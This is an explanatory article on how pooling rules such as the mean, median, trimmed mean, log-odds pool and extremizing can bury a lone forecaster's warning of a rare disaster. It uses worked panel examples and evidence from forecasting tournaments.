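# How forecast aggregation can bury minority early warnings of tail risk

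## How a panel's forecasts become one number

Forecast aggregation, or pooling, combines several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Meteorologists, epidemiologists, intelligence agencies and economic policymakers all do it, and the person who has to act on the result often sees only the combined figure. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, start with a typical case. A hurricane threatens Miami, the governor of Florida must decide whether to order an evacuation, and several weather models put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. The governor needs one number, and the simplest way to get it is to take the mean, or linear pool, which is 35%.

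Pooling forecasts has a good record on ordinary questions but can fail on tail risks, which are improbable and very harmful events. Most of a panel may put the probability of such an event close to zero while one member, who has noticed something or reasons differently, puts it much higher. That member may well be wrong, but if they are right, the combined forecast can still be so low that nobody acts on it.

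### Odds and log-odds

People usually state forecasts as probabilities, but some pooling rules work on odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% forecast has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, here 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 in this example. A 50% forecast has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds, with no lower limit.

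Converting probabilities to log-odds changes which forecasts count as close together. The steps from 0.1% to 1% and from 40% to 40.9% are both 0.9 percentage points, but in log-odds the first is about sixty times as large as the second. The log-odds pool averages the forecasts on this scale and converts the result back into a probability, so the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. Neyman and Roughgarden describe this as averaging the experts' evidence, whereas the linear pool averages their probabilities.

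### Scoring and calibration

A scoring rule grades a forecast against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

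| Forecast | Odds | Log-odds | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log score, event happens | Log score, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.010 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 0.640 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.223 |

Some tournaments add up the squared differences for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier score and makes the scale run from 0 to 2. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that a 90% forecast on this scale scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

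Both rules are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* on the forecasting site Metaculus shows what can go wrong with a rule that isn't proper. Suppose the score were the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer averages −0.45 and the 5% answer −0.54, so exaggerating lowers the expected score.

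Proper rules can still barely distinguish between very low probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that choosing the log score means treating 1% and 0.1% as quite different forecasts, while choosing the Brier score means treating them as very similar. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1%. A forecaster who says 0.1% does worse than an accurate colleague by an average of 0.00008 Brier points per question, far too little to affect a ranking. Under the log score, cutting a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.009 each time the event doesn't happen and loses 2.3 when it does. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) raises the wider concern that proper rules may give the tail too little weight because they measure performance across the whole range of outcomes.

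Grading forecasters only on the disasters that occurred would not solve the problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a paper on forecasting in simulated worlds, notes that this method rewards those who overstate the danger. Judging lone experts by the famous cases in which they were right has the same flaw.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occurs. Checking this for rare events takes a very large number of questions. Someone who correctly says 0.1% on a thousand independent questions should expect one event, but has a 37% chance of seeing none. Someone who says 0.1% when the true figure is 0.2% still has a 14% chance of seeing none. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) argues that forecasts of extreme events need their own evaluation tools, and *ForecastBench-Sim*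 cites earlier findings that calibration on questions in general carries over poorly to rare events. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that events a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance happen about once in a thousand times.

### The action threshold

How high a probability must be to justify acting depends on the cost of protection and the loss it would prevent. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, an event that has probability p and would cause a loss of L carries an expected loss of p × L. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when p exceeds C/L, which is called the action threshold. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user of weather forecasts should take whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. If protection costs 1 and the loss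 is 100, the threshold is 1%.

The formula assumes that protection works completely and that only the average loss matters. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers someone who worries more about a very large total loss. The worked example covers thirty days, each with a one-in-thirty chance of a damaging event, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses are lowest when the warning system raises a false alarm on 8% of the uneventful days, but the risk of an extreme total loss is lowest when it does so on 23%. People who could not withstand the worst case should therefore accept more false alarms, which in practice means a lower threshold.

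The same mathematics also supports restraint. As events become rarer and forecasting skill fades, as it typically does for extremes, warnings beat inaction on average only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur. Acting on every high forecast would produce too many warnings to meet that condition.

### A panel of ten

Ten people forecast a disaster that would cause a loss of 100. Protection would prevent that loss and costs 1, so the threshold for acting is a probability of 1%. Nine of the forecasters put the probability at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. Protection saves an expected 0.1 if the nine are right, which is less than it costs, and an expected 20 if the tenth is right.

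A warning is buried when one forecast is high enough to justify action but the reported pooled number is too low for anyone to act on. In this panel, the 20% forecast is twenty times the 1% threshold for action. The panel's mean is about 2%, which is still above the threshold, but its median, or middle forecast, is 0.1%, so the warning is buried if the median is reported.

Under this definition, a buried warning may be a false alarm that the panel did well to suppress, but nobody can be sure of that beforehand. A low pooled number does not always mean that a warning has been buried. If the tenth forecaster had said 0.5%, no member of the panel would have favoured protection, and pooling would have hidden no disagreement that mattered for the decision.

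### Where the data come from

Much of the evidence on pooling comes from four geopolitical forecasting tournaments held from 2011 to 2015 and sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community. Five university teams each recruited forecasters and looked for the best way to elicit and combine their probabilities. The team with the lowest average Brier score won. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Good Judgment Project won every year, with over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

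One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418. As an experiment within the tournament, the project randomly assigned people to work alone, work alone with a view of the crowd's forecasts, join a team, or trade in a prediction market. It also grouped the top 2% of each year's forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams.

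Metaculus is a public website where thousands of volunteers make forecasts about science, technology, health and politics. Its headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On yes-or-no questions, the site accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the nine low forecasters on the panel of ten would be at the 0.1% minimum. A forecaster who believed the risk was one in a million would have to enter a probability a thousand times higher.

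The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came closest to the subject of tail risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary, reverses the two numbers, but 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament, which supports Williams's count. The organisers recruited the experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams cautions against treating the biorisk experts among them as representative of their field.

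Participants first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, which the organisers later merged for another round of debate and new forecasts. Because forecasts about the year 2100 cannot yet be scored, participants could instead earn money for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed their views much over four months of discussion, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

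### Why pool at all

Pooling persists because a pooled forecast is usually more accurate than the typical individual's. When people err independently, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel.

If the hurricane hits Miami, the three models' Brier scores are 0.81, 0.56 and 0.09, an average of 0.49, while the mean forecast of 35% scores better, at 0.42. If it misses, the models average 0.19 and the mean forecast scores 0.12. The improvement is 0.065 either way, which equals the variance of the three forecasts, so the more a panel disagrees, the more the mean forecast improves on its members' average score. Neyman and Roughgarden prove more generally that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling method that maximises the guaranteed improvement over an expert picked at random. This method is the linear pool for the Brier score and the log-odds pool for the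 log score.

Tournament results support the theory. In the XPT, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), which covers a contest that combined forecasts with investment decisions, found that averages of the top teams' forecasts consistently beat the best single participant. An average that included about half of all the teams was still about as accurate as the best participant.

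These results hold over many questions, but on any one question some member of the panel may be much closer to the outcome than the pool. If the hurricane hits, for example, the model that forecast 70% scores 0.09 and the pool scores 0.42. Over a long series of ordinary questions that hardly matters, because a different member is closest each time, but the losses from a single catastrophe can't even out this way.

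### Four places where a warning can be lost

A warning can disappear before the forecasts are pooled if forecasters influence one another. In their review of research on teams, psychologists from the Good Judgment Project list groupthink, cascades in which people follow earlier opinions, and a repeated failure to search for information that only some members hold. Suppose the tenth forecaster sees nine answers of 0.1% and lowers their own from 20% to 5%. The panel's mean then falls to about 0.6%, below the threshold, although the forecaster's private evidence has not changed. Contact between forecasters can also improve accuracy. In the first year of the IARPA tournaments, people who could see the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than those who worked alone, and teams were more accurate still.

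The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In a public survey connected with the XPT, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. Readers discussed this result in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among the tournament's participants.

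The pooling rule can also bury a minority warning. Metaculus designed its Community Prediction to be "fairly insensitive to outliers", which protects the figure from a careless or mischievous user who enters 99%. The same design limits the influence of a well-informed user who enters 20% when everyone else enters 0.1%.

Organisers who have past scores can also use them to weight some forecasters more heavily than others. With equal weights, the tenth member of the panel counts for a tenth of the result. If a mediocre record on short-range questions cuts that share to 4%, and the other nine split the rest, the weighted mean falls to 0.9%, which hides the tenth member's warning.

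Finally, a warning that is reflected in the pooled forecast can still be lost when the forecast is reported. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author later said that they had meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase more favourably. Reporting only a mean can also hide a warning. Ten forecasts of 2.1% have almost the same mean as nine of 0.1% and one of 20%, so a decision-maker who receives only "2%" cannot tell that there is a dissenter to question. XPT teams had to record the case for higher and lower forecasts beside their median, so a reader could find the dissent.

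## What means, medians and trimming do to a lone high forecast

In the earlier panel of ten, nine forecasts are 0.1%, one is 20%, and the threshold for action is 1%. Four common pooling rules give results ranging from 0.1% to about 2%, and only one puts the risk above the threshold. In the formulas, p₁ to pₙ are the n forecasts.

- The mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle forecast when all of them are in order, or the average of the two middle ones when n is even.
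- The trimmed mean drops the k highest and the k lowest forecasts and averages the other n − 2k. Trimming 10% from each end of a panel of ten means k = 1.
- The log-odds pool is O / (1 + O), where O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds.

The panel's mean is (9 × 0.1% + 20%) / 10, or 2.09%. When the forecasts are sorted, the fifth and sixth are both 0.1%, so the median is 0.1%. Trimming removes the 20% forecast and one of the 0.1% forecasts, and the remaining eight average 0.1%. The log-odds pool averages nine values of −6.91 and one of −1.39 to get −6.35, which converts to 0.17%.

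| Rule | Dissenter says 20% | Dissenter says 90% | Forecasts of 20% needed to pass the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.09% | 9.09% | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.17% | 0.25% | 5 |

The median and the trimmed mean stay the same however high the lone dissenter's forecast is. The log-odds pool responds weakly: the dissenter would have to give odds of about 11 million to one in favour of the disaster before the pool reached 1%. On Metaculus, where the highest permitted forecast is 99.9%, one person could raise the pool to 0.4% at most. A second forecast of 20% raises the trimmed mean from 0.1% to 2.6%, because trimming removes only one of the two high forecasts.

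The mean can bury a warning too. In a panel of ten, a lone forecast has to be at least 9.1% to lift the mean to the 1% threshold, so a forecast of 5%, five times the threshold, would not be enough. Larger panels dilute a warning further. If the dissenter has 22 colleagues at 0.1%, the mean falls just below 1%, and with 99 such colleagues it falls to 0.3%.

### The case for trimming

Forecasts near zero tend to err upwards. Someone who means 0.1% can err downwards by at most 0.1 percentage points, but a slip or a misreading can put them at 10% or 50%. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) describe how random error pushes small probabilities up and large ones down, so the mean ends up too close to 50%.

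Researchers measured how averaging and trimming affected Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Among untrained people working alone, averaging improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by cancelling noise, but added bias and discarded information offset 0.02 of that gain. Enough trimming removed almost all of the added bias in this group, but trimming made a negligible difference among superforecasters. The evidence therefore favours trimming for a crowd of casual volunteers much more than for a panel of proven forecasters. Even for volunteers, the researchers note that there is no principled way to decide how much to trim before the outcomes are known.

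The same study warns that means, medians and trimmed means all treat disagreement as noise, so they lose information when people disagree because one of them knows something the others don't. In the tournament data, this loss was visible shortly before questions closed, when attentive forecasters could see news before others did.

A headline median can also be far from the mean in practice. In 2022, 203 Metaculus users forecast how many people would catch monkeypox that year. The site pooled their probability distributions and reported the median, about 248,000 infections. The essay *Metaculus and medians* calculates that the mean of the same pooled distribution was about 1.7 million, with a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. A health planner who read only the headline would have seen a seventh of the expected number of cases. However, the essay questions whether users had thought hard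 about the upper tail. Taking the top 5% of the distribution more literally would raise the mean to 4.7 million, and few forecasters are likely to have considered whether that figure made sense.

### Forecasts close to zero

The log-odds pool stays low on the panel of ten because forecasts close to 0% or 100% have the most influence on it. On the log-odds scale, a forecast of 0.1% is 6.91 away from even odds, while a forecast of 20% is only 1.39 away.

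In the reverse case, nine forecasters say 2%, which is enough to justify protection, and the tenth says one in a million. The mean is 1.8%, but the log-odds pool is 0.75%, which is too low to justify protection even though nine of the ten forecasters would each have acted. If the sceptic says one in a billion, the mean is still 1.8% and the log-odds pool drops to 0.38%. If the sceptic says exactly zero, the log-odds are minus infinity and the pool is zero, even if the other nine still say 2%. Similarly, a single forecast of exactly 100% makes the pool 100%, and if one person says 0% and another says 100%, the pool is undefined.

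Formal definitions rule these cases out. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, defines the pool of two people's probabilities only if both give a probability above zero to at least one outcome in common. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) requires every forecaster to give every outcome a nonzero probability. Researchers with real data often change forecasts of 0% and 100% instead. The 2022 study by Satopää and colleagues replaced 0% with 1% and 100% with 99%. That does little harm on ordinary geopolitical questions, but on a tail risk it can decide the result. If the nine low forecasters on the panel had said zero, the replacement alone would have put the log-odds pool at 1.4%, above the threshold for action.

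A minimum permitted forecast has a similar effect. If the nine believe the risk is one in a million and the rules let them report that, the mean falls only from 2.09% to 2.00%, while the log-odds pool falls from 0.17% to 0.0003%. Few people could justify choosing between one in a thousand and one in a million for an event that has never happened, yet the log-odds pool depends heavily on that choice.

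### Sevilla's case for the log-odds pool

Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, regards this sensitivity as a strength. In his example, an outsider who knows little about an event gives it a 10% chance, and an insider gives it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 5% in both cases, although the insider's two answers differ tenfold. The log-odds pool is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. Sevilla objects to the mean because it lets the vague forecast overwrite the precise one.

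The example is persuasive largely because it labels one forecaster as better informed. As one critic replied to Sevilla, a forecaster known to be better informed deserves more weight under any rule. The insider might also be the one who is worried. Suppose an outsider says 0.1% and an engineer who has seen cracks in the dam says 10%. The log-odds pool is again 1.04%, because the rule weights both forecasts equally regardless of who has the privileged information.

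Sevilla's theoretical argument for the log-odds pool is that it is externally Bayesian. This means that when forecasters agree on how strongly new evidence counts, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose everyone on the panel of ten considers a piece of evidence ten times as likely if the disaster is coming than if it isn't. Each forecaster multiplies their odds by ten, so 0.1% becomes 0.99% and 20% becomes 71%. The log-odds pool is 1.7% in either order, but the mean is 8.0% if the forecasters update first and 17.6% if they pool first.

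The same critic considered this property a defect, because new evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. If we treat the ten forecasters as rival hypotheses with equal starting weights, Bayes' rule raises the dissenter's weight from 10% to 24%, because the dissenter found the evidence less surprising than the other nine did. The weighted mean of the updated forecasts is then 17.6%, the same as the result of pooling before updating. So the mean is consistent if the weights change with the evidence.

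Pettigrew and Weisberg also point out that geometric pooling can get the direction of the evidence right but understate its strength. In their example, two people start with the same opinion about a coin, then one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. If they combine their probabilities for the coin's bias geometrically, the result is the same as if someone had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, even though they have seen 200 tosses between them.

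### Ord's case for the mean

The philosopher Toby Ord, who works on existential risk, compared the mean and the log-odds pool by the decisions they lead to. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 with probability p, and two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth 25.25 on average and is the better option. The log-odds pool is about 1%, so the gamble is worth only about 5 and the certain option is better. Ord thought the mean led to the better choice.

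He then lowered the second expert's forecast to 0.0000001%. The mean hardly changes, but the log-odds pool becomes so small that the gamble looks worse than the certain option even if the prize is a thousand times larger. If the second expert says zero, no prize is big enough to make the gamble look better. Ord found this unacceptable when the other expert, who may well be right, still says 10%.

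Expected value is proportional to probability, so averaging the probabilities gives the same answer as averaging the expected values. On average, the ten panel members expect protection to save 2.09, which is more than its cost of 1.

Ord acknowledged that the mean can fail and gave an example. Two experts put the annual chance that an institution will collapse at 10% and 0.1%, which implies expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. Averaging the lifetimes gives 505 years, but the mean probability of 5.05% implies only about 20 years, and the log-odds pool about 100. Averaging probabilities can mislead badly when the quantity that matters is not proportional to the probability.

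Ord concluded from this that decision-makers should ideally keep and use the whole set of forecasts. Sevilla thought they should settle on one best probability and use it for every purpose. In his view, the spread of opinion matters mainly for deciding whether to look for more information. He also recommended publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the forecasts, along with the number of forecasters. These percentiles would reveal a sizeable minority but could miss a lone dissenter. If one forecaster in a panel of a hundred says 20% and the rest say 0.1%, all three percentiles are 0.1%.

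### Rival models and considered opinions

The exchange partly settled the question. The mean is the correct rule if the forecasts come from models with incompatible assumptions and exactly one of the models is right. Sevilla preferred the log-odds pool if each forecaster has already weighed all the arguments, including the other forecasters'.

Suppose engineers have two theories about a dam's foundations. The chance of failure is 0.1% under the first and 20% under the second, which is the dissenter's. If the dissenter's theory has a probability w of being right, then by the laws of probability the overall risk is w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.1%, which passes 1% once w exceeds about 4.5%. Anyone who accepts this two-theory description can therefore decide about protection by asking whether the dissenter's theory has more than about a 1 in 22 chance of being right. The panel's plain mean gives the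 dissenter a weight of 10%.

The second half is less well supported. A forecaster who settles on 20% after careful thought has already allowed for the possibility that the majority is right, so treating that forecast as a rival model would count the uncertainty twice. But Sevilla admitted that his preference for the log-odds pool in such cases rested on intuition. Another participant in the discussion objected that people's judgments are models too, and that models can share some assumptions and not others.

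Someone who gives even a 1% chance to a theory under which the risk is 20% must forecast at least 0.2% to be consistent. Each panel member who forecasts 0.1% has therefore either rejected the dissenter's theory almost completely or not thought about it. If they haven't thought about it, their forecast is not a considered opinion about the whole question, and the argument for the log-odds pool doesn't apply.

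Sevilla made an exception when someone asked him how to combine estimates of extinction risk that came from fitting different probability distributions to the same data. He favoured the mean. He reasoned that if one distribution dominates the mean, the uncertainty comes mostly from the possibility of a fat tail, and the priority is to find out whether that possibility can be excluded. He reserved the median for data with badly calibrated outliers that the analyst can't remove.

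### The three-card example

Ord also showed that no formula of this kind can be right in every case. In one example, a dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives one each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately write down the probability that C will win.

Both players write 50%. A player who held the king would have written 0%, so neither of them has it. C must have the king and is certain to win. The correct combined forecast is therefore 100%, but the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the log-odds pool all give 50%, as does any other rule that stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. To get 100%, the person combining the forecasts has to know what each player could see.

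Sevilla replied that pooling works well when each extra forecast adds less information than the one before. The card game breaks that condition because each forecast provides little information until it is combined with the other. He thought the condition was reasonable and that real panels often meet it.

The failure also occurs outside card games. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää assumes that forecasters are calibrated and that each has a finite amount of information. He proves that a rule cannot make full use of their information if, whenever they disagree, its result is strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts. The mean and the log-odds pool are both such rules. In his example, one doctor reads a patient's scan, another reads the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who saw both results would be more confident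 than either doctor, but every average of their forecasts is 90%.

When an event is rare, the average of two forecasts can be very far from the probability they jointly imply. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2024) considers a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of those who test positive on one test, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on a second test, 20% do. If the tests' errors are independent, the odds that a baby who is positive on both has the trait are (0.99/0.01) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8), or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98.3%. In the paper's surveys, people tended to give answers such as 14%, 45% or 70%, and 45% is the average of 70% and 20%.

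Under the same formula, two mild warnings can add up to a serious one. If the base rate of a disaster is 0.1% and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 2%, the combined probability is 29%, whereas any average of their forecasts is 2%.

Suppose all ten forecasters on the panel start from a base rate of 0.1%. Those who have no evidence either way will repeat that figure, so under Bayes' rule their forecasts don't affect the pooled forecast. If the nine low forecasters are all in this position, and the dissenter is calibrated and has real evidence, the correct pooled forecast is the dissenter's 20%. If instead all ten have studied the same evidence with equal skill, the 20% is probably a mistake and the correct figure is close to 0.1%. The ten numbers are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two cases.

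*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) bounds how much higher expected squared error can be for an aggregator who doesn't know how two forecasts arose than for one who knows exactly. If the forecasters' evidence is independent once the underlying situation is fixed, a weighted log-odds rule keeps this gap to at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee a gap below 0.0234. Without any assumption about how the evidence overlaps, the smallest gap any rule can guarantee is 0.25, which an aggregator can achieve by ignoring both forecasts and always answering 50%.

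### Accuracy on past questions

The log-odds pool has the better record on ordinary questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. Its proposed method, which extremizes the log-odds pool, beat several widely used rules. According to Sevilla, the plain log-odds pool also had better Brier scores than the mean and the median.

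A later test used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, half of which had 78 or more forecasters. It scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log score, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favoured | Log score, recent forecasts favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.130 | −0.409 | 0.116 | −0.370 |
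| Median | 0.134 | −0.417 | 0.121 | −0.380 |
| Mean | 0.138 | −0.438 | 0.122 | −0.392 |

The rules rank in the same order in every column, though favouring recent forecasts improved each rule by more than switching rules did. On a more recent set of 330 questions the gaps were smaller, with Brier scores of 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094. Part of the log-odds pool's advantage may come from giving more extreme results than the mean, regardless of how it treats individual forecasts. More extreme results help when a crowd is too cautious, as Metaculus users were in the site's early years. However, extremizing by a fixed factor of 2.5 made the log score worse.

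None of this is evidence about forecasts below 1%. The Metaculus test read forecasts from a grid that ran from 1% to 99%. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which uses data from the same geopolitical tournament as the 69-event study, explains that forecasters gave probabilities to two decimal places, so they could enter 0.00 or 0.01 but nothing in between. Research on AI forecasters has a similar gap. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of language models by linear pooling, with weights learned from past questions. In 11 of 16 comparisons, they found a pair of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest one. However, their calibration measure sorts forecasts into ten equal bands, so it groups together all forecasts below 10%.

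Finer data would help little under the Brier score, which barely distinguishes between low forecasts. If the true risk on the panel's question were 2%, a pooled forecast of 0.17% would score worse on average than one of 2%, but by less than a tenth of the gap between the log-odds pool and the median in the Metaculus test.

The rules also give similar results on questions where the forecasts are moderate. In Sevilla's simulations with ten forecasts, the mean and the log-odds pool typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts lay between 10% and 90%. When the forecasts ran from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference could reach 18 points. The choice of rule therefore matters most when some forecasts are extreme, which is where the tests provide the least evidence.

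### Fat-tailed human judgment

Whether a forecast of 20% looks like a warning or a mistake depends partly on how often people stray far from their group for no good reason. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* (Lobo and Yao, 2025) examines this in 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts of quantities. Most earlier work had assumed that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur.

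The data did not fit the assumption that errors are normally distributed. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* describes the errors with a family of curves in which a shape parameter of 2 gives the normal distribution and 1 gives the double exponential, which has much fatter tails. Most of the fitted values fell between 0.9 and 1.6. About one estimate in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the centre under a normal distribution, compared with about one in 290 under a double exponential. Large disagreements were also about equally frequent among more and less expert people. A lone outlier is thus less remarkable than a normal distribution suggests, which weakens the case for treating it as a sign of special knowledge.

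The mean is the best estimate of the centre when errors are normal, and the median is best when they follow a double exponential distribution. For data in between, Lobo and Yao propose averaging the mean and the median. On the panel of ten, this gives 1.1%, just above the threshold for action. Averaging the mean and median of the log-odds instead gives 0.13%, which is below it. The study dealt with quantities rather than probabilities, so it doesn't settle which scale to use.

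In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examines decades of expert forecasts of quantities and finds errors so fat-tailed that the average of the experts' best guesses may never converge. Adding more experts makes the average worse, however the analyst weights them. Cooke recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution and pooling the distributions. With this method, larger and more diverse panels do help. For a flood, each expert would estimate how likely the water is to reach each of several heights, instead of giving one best guess at the peak.

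## Extremizing: pushing the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1

Many analysts adjust a pooled forecast before they report it. They extremize it, which means moving it away from a reference point, usually 50%. The standard method multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor a greater than 1. For a pooled probability p, the extremized probability is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't move. Lower forecasts move towards 0 and higher ones towards 100%.

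With a = 2.5, a pooled forecast of 30% becomes 11%, about a third of what it was. Smaller probabilities shrink by a much larger factor. On the panel of ten, the mean falls from 2.09% to about 0.007%, and the log-odds pool falls from 0.17% to about 0.00001%, or 1 in 8 million. The mean was the only one of the four pooling rules that put the panel above the 1% threshold, and extremizing with a = 1.2 is enough to bring it below.

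Extremizing also can't restore any influence a dissenter lost in pooling. Powell, Satopää and colleagues point out in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that the adjustment acts only on the pooled number, so the majority and the minority keep the same relative weights. Ten forecasts of 2.09% have the same mean as the panel, so extremizing turns both into 0.007%.

### Why averages tend to be too cautious

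*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the caution of pooled forecasts partly to random error, which pulls the mean towards 50%. The median is not affected in this way, and arguably neither is the log-odds pool.

Their other explanation, which applies to all three rules, is that forecasters hedge because they know they have only some of the available information. Someone who had seen all the evidence could be more confident, as in the earlier example of the two doctors. Baron and colleagues show that one formula can roughly correct both distortions, though the mean and the median need different factors.

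Neither explanation justifies the panel's extremized forecast of 0.007%, which is fifteen times lower than any member's forecast. If the 20% forecast is a random error, the mean should come down, but only to the 0.1% that everyone else gave. If the dissenter has real evidence that the others lack, the mean may already be too low.

### Shared and separate evidence

How far to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should put the probability that the coin has two heads at 2/3. If two forecasters both report 2/3, the right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips of that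 coin.

Their general model treats the information about an event as a pool of tiny pieces, each counting for or against it. The event happens if the pieces add up to a positive total. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the probability that the whole total is positive. The benchmark is an imaginary observer who has seen every piece that at least one forecaster has seen. The ideal extremizing factor is the one that turns the average forecast into this observer's forecast. (The model uses the probit scale, which behaves much like log-odds.)

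Suppose N forecasters each see a share δ of the pool, any two of them have a fraction λ of their pieces in common, and the whole group has seen a share δ′. The ideal factor varies from case to case around a central value of

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′)).

Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pieces and both say 70%. If they share no pieces, the factor is 2.65 and the right combined forecast is 92%. If they share half their pieces, the central factor is 1.5, and the best estimate from their two forecasts alone is 77%. If they see exactly the same pieces, the factor is 1 and the combined forecast stays at 70%.

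Satopää and colleagues conclude that analysts should extremize more when a panel is large, expert and diverse, and less when its members collaborate, use the same sources or face a hard question. They also prove that, when forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve the average forecast than worsen it.

These results assume that the event had a 50% chance before anyone saw any evidence. The model uses that figure for simplicity, and other starting points were left to later work. The assumption fits rare disasters poorly because their starting probability is far below 50%.

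### The reference point

Suppose the basket holds 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin. The starting probability of drawing the two-headed coin is 0.1%, and a forecaster who sees one flip land heads should say 0.2%. If two forecasters each see a different flip land heads, the right combined forecast is 0.4%. Their average forecast is still 0.2%, which is too low, and multiplying its log-odds by 2.5 would cut it to 0.00002%.

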